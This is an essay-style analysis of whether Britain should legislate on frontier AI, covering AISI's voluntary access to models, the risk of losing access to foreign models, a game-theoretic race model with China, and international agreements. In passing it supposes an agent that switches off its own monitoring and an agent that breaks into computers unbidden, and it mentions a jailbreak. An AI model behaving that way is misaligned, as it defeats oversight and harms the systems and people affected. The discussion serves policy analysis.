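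The Dumfries House Principles are less specific than the Seoul commitments, which let an outsider check whether a company had published a framework by February 2025. The principles came out of confidential discussions that followed the King's meeting with the companies in Scotland in September 2026. They call for "prudence at the frontier", human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation presents them as values to guide choices, so it would be unfair to call them failed regulation. At the launch George Osborne, the former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, spoke of a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", a standard that an outsider would struggle to check.

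When California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory, legislators could build on those that several large developers had already written voluntarily. This supports Narayan's view that practice can usefully come before law. But California enacted its law about 16 months after the Seoul summit, while British ministers are still relying on voluntary frameworks.

### Whether existing law is enough

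Ministers also say that Britain already regulates AI through the bodies that oversee each sector. In December Reynolds said the country relies on this kind of oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This approach works well when AI is part of a familiar product. If a hospital buys software that misreads scans, the medical devices regulator can act, and it knows much more about scans than an AI regulator would. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans is still accountable to the financial regulator.

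The sector approach leaves a gap before a model is built into a product or service. While a developer is training a model or using it internally, there may be no patient, borrower or broadcaster involved, and so no sector regulator responsible for it. An agent can also do damage that fits no existing offence. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain access to a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors would struggle to apply that to a break-in that an agent carried out and no person intended.

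Emergency powers do little to fill the gap. The lawyer John Buyers mentioned the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as one of the general laws that might apply, but ministers can use it only when an emergency has happened or is about to happen, and regulations made under it lapse after 30 days. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords asked in September 2026 for specific emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous AI systems. A switch under British control could cut off a system running in a British data centre, or perhaps block access to one abroad, but it could not turn off the foreign computers.

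Narayan's most surprising claim is that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. Buyers thought this was overstated, and said that in practice Narayan was describing the difficulty and expense of getting rights over enormous datasets, which a wealthy company could overcome.

The courts have not settled the question either. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, told Breese that he knew of no leading British case on training AI with copyright material. The closest was a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then rejected its claim of secondary infringement, ruling that the model did not store copies of the pictures.

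That case shows a bigger problem with Narayan's argument than the one the lawyers raised. Even if training a frontier model in Britain were a serious crime, the law would not apply to a model that a company trained in California and sold to a British hospital. A copyright claim also has nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous, because a developer with every licence it needs could still build one that helps people make weapons.

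Narayan also said that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain because the country lacks the infrastructure. He put its data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said that he wanted more. The government estimated capacity at 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 and expected it to reach between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. Ministers are therefore working to remove one of the barriers that Narayan cited as reassurance.

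### What testers cannot do by consent

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree.

Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, which is evidence that diplomacy can work. But if AISI had a secure right to see the models, keeping that access would not have required meetings at Dumfries House and the United Nations. Narayan also said that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. AISI gives ministers a separate assessment, but it still needs the companies' permission to see their models.

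A harder test would come if AISI and a developer disagreed. Suppose AISI finds that a model will help a novice grow a dangerous virus, four days before the developer intends to publish the weights. The developer reads the results differently. AISI can explain its findings and alert ministers, who can telephone the chief executive. If the developer still goes ahead, ministers have no power designed to stop it. More staff would make AISI's finding more reliable but would not prevent the release.

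### Whether powers would spoil the cooperation

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that legal powers could leave AISI knowing less, because companies might become less candid or withhold models from Britain altogether. A developer that trusts AISI can give it an unfinished model, switch off the safeguards for a test, or let its engineers discuss a failure by phone. If the same officials could impose fines, the company's lawyers might insist on supplying only what the law required, and Parliament would find it difficult to require such informal help by law.

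This is a reasonable worry, and other industries have faced it. American aviation has a powerful regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but since 1976 pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes in confidence to a separate system run by NASA. The FAA generally does not use those reports to punish people, though accidents and crimes are excluded. Britain could leave AISI as a scientific body and give enforcement to another body. It would still need rules about what AISI could pass on, and companies might not trust them at first.

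Early experience in the EU gives the worry limited support. Officials had not been able to get adequate documents from OpenAI and Anthropic through goodwill alone, and the AI Office's formal powers gave them another way to ask. It is too soon to know whether companies have become more guarded with European officials as a result, which is the effect British officials would most want to measure.

### Doing both

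Ministers have begun to legislate while they build expertise and defences. In his October statement, Narayan said he was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and water, so that it dealt better with AI. He mentioned reporting near misses and learning from AI incidents. The government put forward an amendment a week later, on 19 October.

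Accounts of the bill's scope differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand AI security incidents and stop them recurring, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith says the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

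If Smith is right, ministers were seeking a power to require tests several weeks before Reynolds argued against a duty to submit models for testing. These positions are compatible, because a reserve power over suppliers of essential services is narrower than a duty on every frontier developer before every release. But it is difficult to argue that Britain must finish building its institutions before it legislates when the government is adding an enabling power to a bill in its last stages. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

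Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. The clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Parliament to have only one real opportunity to examine it. If the government had published a draft AI bill earlier, it could have taken its time consulting companies and critics on the same power. Delaying legislation until institutions are ready can therefore lead to a rushed law.

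Expertise and law compete for some things, such as parliamentary time and the attention of the few officials who understand both models and statutes. Narayan's order of work also makes sense for rules whose content depends on what the testers discover. Parliament would be unwise to fix the level of biological knowledge at which a model becomes too dangerous before AISI knows how to measure it reliably. But a right to obtain a model, or a duty on companies to report incidents, should come before the expertise, because AISI needs the information to become expert.

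## The argument that a national law could cost access to foreign models

A right to test AI models would be of little use if developers responded by keeping their models out of Britain. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, relied heavily on this risk when he argued against a testing law in his BBC interview of 6 December. Faisal quotes him as saying it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step and lose "access to the frontier models" as a result.

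Reynolds starts from the fact that the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a lag, from China. *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (Mills, 2026) reports his warning that the economy would suffer if a legal duty led developers to withhold these models. Business Quarter adds that Britain might also lack the technology it needs to deal with the risks. Reynolds concluded that a law with these effects would do more harm than good, but he spoke only of what would happen if Britain lost access, which leaves open how likely that is.

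Few people dispute that Britain depends on foreign companies for frontier models. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because people can download them and don't need the developer's continuing consent. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a group that promotes open technology, said the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared to match the best frontier models, though American companies have since released stronger ones.

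There is also good evidence that defenders use foreign models. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites.

But "access" can mean the public's use of a model or AISI's chance to test it early. If the public loses access, businesses, hospitals and security teams have to use an older or weaker model. If AISI loses early access, the public may still get the model, but the government learns about its dangers no sooner than anyone else. A law could cause either loss without the other, since a developer might keep selling in Britain while giving AISI only what the statute demanded, or skip the British market and still let AISI run its tests. Reynolds's warning covers both kinds of access, while Constantin reports that officials were worried about AISI's.

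### How often models reach Britain late

The most thorough evidence on public access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each with the American release, and counted models that arrived late together with those that never arrived.

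Researchers found that 7 per cent of releases (about 26) were late or missing in Britain and 11 per cent (about 41) in the EU. Using public sources, they tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, roughly the British and EU cases combined. If regulation caused the same share in both places, it delayed or blocked about one release in 17 in Britain. Companies have some reason to blame regulators when a product is late, so causes are hard to establish from public statements.

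Data protection laws were the main rules that caused delays, especially as they apply to training on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

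The 7 per cent figure counts a week's wait and a permanent absence equally, but the length of the delays matters as much as their number. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build on it from the same day as Americans.

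Consumer products have taken longer. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and Google's AI search summaries reached it nine months after. Meta also had the highest rate of late or missing models in GovAI's data, at about 15 per cent in Britain and 26 per cent in the EU.

Delays became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain or the EU. Smith wrote in October that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access, but the delays described in the study she cited had mostly stopped.

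GovAI suggests that the companies became more commercial and that regulators made clearer how data protection law applied to AI. It also thinks the EU had more delays than Britain under similar laws because its regulators were slower to clarify the rules and enforced them more aggressively. If so, uncertainty about a rule may deter developers as much as the rule itself, and a testing law with a clear procedure and a deadline could avoid many of the delays. But such a law would delay every model it covered for testing, whereas data protection law delayed only some.

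John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), wants policymakers to treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules. Regulation has sometimes kept models out of Britain, which supports Reynolds's mechanism, but the study gives little support to the fear of losing access to frontier models altogether.

### Selling under European rules

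Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. Parliament does have that legal power, and Britain already sets terms for foreign cars and medicines. But a developer who dislikes the terms can decline to sell in Britain, so Reynolds's main worry remains.

Developers have not declined to sell in the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5 there on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties on general-purpose models began, and Google followed with Gemini 3 in November. Open Future, a European think tank, reports these releases in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, where it complains that neither company had published the meaningful summary of training data that the Act requires.

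Compliance was still patchy a year later. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also reports that its researchers often could not tell which models a summary covered. So developers stayed in the EU partly because they could do so without complying fully. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, so whether developers will accept enforcement could not be tested before then. The EU is also an imperfect precedent for a law that requires a model to pass an outside test before release, because it lets developers release models without anyone's permission.

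### Whether Britain has the same leverage

The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million. Companies sometimes apply a large market's rules everywhere because running one system is cheaper than running several, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds this pattern in AI companies' privacy policies, which still use the terms of the EU's data protection law. Of the companies studied, only the French company Mistral mentioned the AI Act. However, the Act's influence is unlikely to show up in privacy policies, since most of its duties on developers concern other things.

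A smaller market is at a greater disadvantage when a law imposes a fixed cost than when it delays sales. Suppose a model would earn its developer £200 million in profit in Britain and, in proportion to population, £1.3 billion in the EU. A £10 million test would take 5 per cent of the British profit and 0.8 per cent of the European profit. The British share is more than six times as large, though still far too small to make leaving worthwhile. Three months of lost sales would take the same share of a year's profit in both markets.

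A company may still leave if it fears that other countries will copy the rule. In 2023 Canada, with about 40 million people, passed a law to make large platforms pay for news. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google threatened to drop news from search, but then agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta could give up news more easily than an AI company could give up selling its best model to British banks, but the case shows that companies sometimes carry out such threats.

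Italy had a better result with ChatGPT. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Italy is slightly smaller than Britain, but it was enforcing an EU-wide law, so OpenAI had to consider that other European regulators might do the same.

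Britain could gain some of that leverage by copying duties that developers already have to meet elsewhere. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, and in October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A company is unlikely to abandon Britain because it has to send a similar report to the British government. A compulsory test before release is newer and gives developers more reason to object.

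### AISI's early access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, so losing early access to models would be a serious setback. AISI lost part of that access in September 2026, although Britain had passed no law and created no regulator.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to a group of American organisations.

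On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan.

In June the American government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) attributes the order to a claimed "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The following month *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may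 now limit European access more than regulation does.

These episodes show that holding back from legislation does not guarantee access. Reynolds could still argue that a country that depends on Washington's goodwill has more reason not to annoy it. This is the strongest form of his argument, since Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety rules. But in September the White House objected specifically to Britain testing models before the United States did. A law that required British testing before a model's release in Britain, but let the Americans finish their tests first, would not conflict with that policy, though it might make British users wait longer.

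A legal right to obtain models would have helped AISI little in September. It would help AISI get models from a reluctant company, but a company under pressure from its own government could avoid the British duty by not releasing the model in Britain. On 19 October, about a week after the reported reversal, ministers proposed the cyber security clause that Smith says would reach foreign developers, so they do not seem to think that every legal power endangers access. Smith opposes the clause for much the same reason that Reynolds opposes a testing law.

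### When a law delays a model by three months

Suppose a British testing law delays a new model's release in Britain by three months while it is on sale in the United States, and attackers already have open-weight tools that are about as good at breaking into computers. The delay does not hinder those attackers, but a British hospital that wants to use the new model to find flaws in its own software has to wait.

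*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses the similar problem of whether a developer should publish a model's weights or restrict access. A restriction delays only people who cannot otherwise get an equally useful tool. In Commey's baseline example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. On those assumptions, 21 per cent of attackers and 16 per cent of defenders would have one after three months, so a short restriction keeps the tool from most of both groups. In the British case, the attackers have a substitute from the first day, so the restriction falls almost entirely on defenders.

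But if attackers can download a comparable tool, the hospital can too, so it loses only the difference between the new model and the best alternative. That difference might be small for a bank with its own security engineers, and large for a hospital that has nobody to run an open-weight model or does not trust a Chinese one. Some defences don't need a new model. When attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions in November, officials followed a rehearsed plan and took services offline to protect personal data, as Andy Burnham told MPs in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

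The delay would also hurt the model's developer and British companies whose American competitors could already use the model. Rival developers with models already on sale would gain, and so would attackers who found British systems less well defended. The public would gain if the test exposed a fault, such as an agent that switches off its own monitoring, and the developer fixed it before British organisations relied on the model. A fix applied worldwide would protect people in other countries too. Without such a fix, the delay would do little to stop criminals abroad from using the American version to attack Britain.

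If the new model would add a tenth to the £38 billion a year that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks AI could bring, a three-month delay for testing would cost about £1 billion. Assuming that weaker defences cost another £200 million and that the fault would do £20 billion of damage in Britain, the delay is worthwhile if the test has more than about a 6 per cent chance of finding the fault and preventing the damage. If criminals abroad could still cause three-quarters of the damage, the chance would have to exceed 24 per cent. Cutting the delay to one month would lower those thresholds to 2 and 8 per cent.

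Parliament could shorten the delay by setting the testers a deadline. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, so much of a three-month wait might be queueing and argument. A law could also let hospitals, banks and government security teams use a model while AISI tested it. Commey points out that early access gives defenders a head start only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute. In this case attackers already have one, so early access would only help defenders catch up.

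To decide the case, ministers would need to know how closely the open-weight tools match the new model at attacking real systems. AISI could measure this by giving both the same hacking tests. Ministers would also need to know how much British defenders would accomplish with the model in three months. The government's pilots in finding software flaws with AI could give a first estimate, if officials compare the newest model with the one it replaced. The chance that a test will catch something the developer missed is harder to estimate, but the best available evidence is AISI's record of tests before release.

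## The argument that one country cannot act alone

Even a perfect British test would not stop someone abroad from using an untested model against Britain. Narayan, the AI minister, made this point at Imperial College in October, saying that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island" and that no single country could deal with such problems alone.

Ministers often argue both that a national rule would be useless, because much of the danger comes from abroad, and that it would be harmful, because it would slow the country's own developers and let rivals pull ahead. A government could be right about one of these claims and wrong about the other.

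### Danger from abroad

A law can be worthwhile even if most of the danger is beyond its reach. Suppose Britain faces an expected harm of 100 from frontier AI, and 80 of it comes from developers and attackers beyond the reach of British law. A law that prevents three-quarters of the remaining 20 would reduce the harm by 15, so it would be worthwhile if its drawbacks amounted to 10 on the same scale. If 90 of the 100 were out of reach, the same law would prevent only 7.5 and would not be worthwhile. The argument that one country cannot act alone therefore depends on how much of the danger a particular law can reach.

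The argument is strongest for containment and open weights, which British law can hardly reach, and much weaker for incident reporting. If companies that do business in Australia had been required to report incidents, ministers there might have learned of the Medicare breach months earlier.

### Competition with China

American officials have made the argument from competition most forcefully. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." That May, a New York Times interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump described a race with adversaries and said American companies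 could win it only if they were "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

US officials opposed global governance of AI for much of 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States totally rejected it. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as saying in June that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through that of restriction. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

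The incidents of 2026 changed what the administration did at home more than what it said abroad. It ordered Anthropic to take two models offline in June, tested new models before British officials could see them, and in October told developers to report security incidents. Yet in late September Trump was still calling for the world to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wanted other countries to follow its AI policy while Trump's own advisers were divided over it.

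The administration took an American company's best models off the market, so its officials evidently think some safety controls are compatible with staying ahead of China. The argument therefore has to be about which controls would give up too much of that lead.

### A race between two countries

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can show when restraint by one country makes sense. Suppose countries A and B each have a leading AI developer, and each government chooses whether to restrain its developer or let it race. A country that restrains its developer loses 1. If only one country races, it gains an advantage worth 4 and the other loses 4. A country that races also suffers 3 in harm from accidents and misuse at home, and causes another 3 in harm to the other country.

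| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −8, B: +1 |
| **A races** | A: +1, B: −8 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B restrains its developer, A gets +1 by racing and −1 by holding back. If B races, A gets −6 by racing and −8 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get −6 each, although each would have got −1 if both had held back. This prisoner's dilemma is the situation Vance described.

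Restraint by A alone is self-defeating here because A gives up 5 (the direct loss from restraint plus the lost advantage) to avoid 3 of harm at home. The outcome for A would be worse if its engineers moved to B and made B's developer more dangerous.

Now suppose racing does 7 units of harm at home instead of 3. Racing then gives A −3 if B holds back and −10 if B races, compared with −1 and −8 for restraint. A is therefore better off restraining its developer even if B never does. In this model, a country does better by restraining whenever the harm it avoids at home is greater than the cost of restraint plus the advantage it loses.

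If a country would suffer the same harm from another country's AI whether or not it regulated its own, that harm gives it no reason to avoid regulating. A dangerous Chinese model is therefore a reason to leave American models unregulated only if American rules would make the Chinese model more dangerous or weaken America's defences against it.

Governments also have more choices than the table includes. A duty to report incidents might cost 0.1 and give up an advantage of 0.2, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 0.3 of harm at home. A long halt to training would give up far more advantage. Competition is a serious objection to one country halting alone, but it does not follow that the country should forgo incident reporting.

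### Verification

A and B would both gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose each promises to restrain its developer and to start racing again if it catches the other breaking the promise. A country that cheats without being caught gets +1 instead of −1, while one whose cheating the other discovers in time gets −6. If the chance of discovery is *v*, the expected result of cheating is:

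(1 − *v*) × 1 + *v* × (−6) = 1 − 7*v*

This is worse than −1 once *v* is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent, so the agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some violations.

The required chance of discovery rises with the advantage a country would gain by racing alone. If that advantage is worth 20 instead of 4, the chance has to be above 78 per cent. Governments that expect recursive self-improvement to give the winner a decisive lead will therefore demand much stricter inspection than those that expect an ordinary commercial advantage. Inspectors also have to discover cheating before the cheater has secured its lead, which may leave them only weeks.

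The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of agreements without inspection. It banned a class of weapons but set up no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

AI training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which helps inspectors. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that these chips should occasionally save a copy of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could compare the copies with the developer's record of how it had trained the model, and monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. This could reveal a large undeclared training run, but it would be less useful for checking whether a company had contained its agents properly or how it was using a trained model.

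Some forms of cooperation need little verification. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has proposed a crisis hotline with China, which would help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither side would gain much by refusing to answer. A limit on capabilities would need more verification, because each side would gain by secretly exceeding it.

### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap may have closed temporarily when Kimi K3 appeared in the summer. But American companies have internal models far stronger than the ones they sell, so comparisons of public models may understate their lead.

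A lag of a given number of months puts a country further behind when progress is faster. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a country seven months behind has models with half the leader's horizon. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag leaves the country with about a quarter of the leader's horizon.

A safety duty threatens this lead more if it slows research than if it only delays each release. If every model must wait two weeks for a test while its developer works on the next one, the developer's products reach the market two weeks late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. If a duty slowed research by 10 per cent, the leader would lose about 1.2 months a year to a rival that kept its pace, and a seven-month lead would last about six years.

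OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth of a seven-month lead, and the first affected only part of its training. If a company can voluntarily stop for that long and stay near the front, a short compulsory test is unlikely to decide the race.

There is little direct evidence on how much safety laws slow research. METR's measurements show that progress sped up over the period in which the EU's duties on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 took effect. That makes a large slowdown from these laws unlikely, though progress might have been slightly faster without them. Both laws mostly require companies to document and manage risks in ways that several companies had already adopted, so there is little evidence from them about how compulsory approval would affect progress.

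Slowing American AI developers might also slow their Chinese competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. If Chinese developers rely on American models in this way, delaying American releases would leave them less to copy.

### What China regulates

China regulates its AI companies. They must register public chatbots before launch and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content. A national safety framework published that month discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it does not bind companies. Chinese developers therefore face some requirements that American ones do not, mostly about what a service tells the public. The rules restrict much less how a company trains or contains a powerful model, which is where American officials fear a disadvantage.

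China's government also sounds more willing to negotiate. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a United Nations (UN) framework. But a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want limits on the leader, and accepting oversight in general falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. The offer would be more convincing if Beijing named the facilities that inspectors could visit.

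### Countries with and without leading developers

The two arguments suit different countries. American officials can reasonably worry about competition, because the United States has leading developers to protect. But they can hardly say that an American law would be useless because the danger is elsewhere, since that law would apply to the companies that build the strongest public models.

Britain is in the opposite position. It can argue with some justification that its laws would not reach most frontier development, but it has few leading developers that a rule could hold back. British ministers' fear of losing access to foreign models is a separate argument, and American worries about China do not strengthen it.

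If countries without developers wait for the United States to act, and the United States waits for China, each country's position looks reasonable and nobody acts. The EU is a partial exception. It hosts few of the leading developers but regulated them anyway, relying on the size of its market.

### What international meetings have produced

If national law covers too little of the danger, the obvious alternative is an international agreement. The table lists the main attempts at one and what each requires.

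| Date | Event | Who took part | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing. They declared that frontier AI could do serious harm |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement; China did not | Nothing. Companies made separate voluntary promises |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | About 60 countries, including China; the US and Britain refused to sign | Nothing |
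| August 2025 | UN resolution on AI | All UN members | The UN must run a scientific panel and a regular dialogue |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | Nothing. The declaration is voluntary |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | At least six governments and about ten companies | Nothing legally. It sets no deadlines |
| 23 November 2026 | UN secretary-general's call | Addressed to all UN members | Nothing. It asks for a framework within a year |
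| November 2027 | G20 summit in Britain | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Not yet agreed |

The summits led to the International AI Safety Report and companies' safety frameworks. But in three years they have not imposed a legal duty on any frontier developer, while several legislatures have.

There is one binding treaty on AI. Members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated it with other countries from 2022, adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The negotiations took about as long as some national laws take to pass. Britain and the United States both signed. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it. It exempts national security and leaves each government to make the hard decisions about how to apply its principles to private companies.

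### The United Nations

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members are to assess the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. Governments can discuss that evidence at the dialogue, which is planned to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

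On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said they could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

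A secretary-general cannot make governments negotiate. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. Including every country also gives negotiators more to settle in the same year. Participants in Barbados wanted controls on frontier models and shared pools of computing power for poorer countries. The request for computing power is reasonable and may win support for an agreement, but it adds to what must be negotiated.

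### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France took a quicker route by starting with whoever was willing. On 9 November about 50 leaders, executives and researchers joined talks he hosted at the Élysée Palace. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signing that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and is open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a version dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

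Who did not sign the Paris Call matters more than the exact number of signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. An agreement without Google, Meta or any Chinese developer leaves out much of frontier AI development.

The declaration's promises are also loose. Developers are to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models under their control. Governments are to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories only recognise the value of better arrangements for incident reports and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked teeth. The text in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety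 and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

The signatories commit themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This promise is awkward for governments that want to wait, because companies can comply with national standards only where they exist. Britain has none for frontier developers, so if it signed, it endorsed a system that depends on the national action its ministers have postponed.

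### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and work towards common global principles and standards (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). He also said that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026)). In November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026 (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would be useful even if the compact failed.

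The G20, unlike the Paris Call, includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of both countries. That condition is hard to meet because the G20 works by consensus and the Trump administration has asked G20 members not to build the kind of oversight that a strong compact might need. Smith (2026) suggests in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' midterm victory could bring closer ties with Europe, but the president will still decide what American negotiators can accept.

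Even if the G20 agreed a declaration, it would have no legal force, and each member would still have to change its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement before dedicated British legislation. If they introduced a bill after the summit in November 2027 and it took 12 months to come into force, as SB 53 did, it would take effect in November 2028, more than four years after the King's Speech that promised it. If officials drafted the bill during the negotiations, the law could be ready around the time of the summit.

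According to The Straits Times, Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit before acting.

### National laws before treaties

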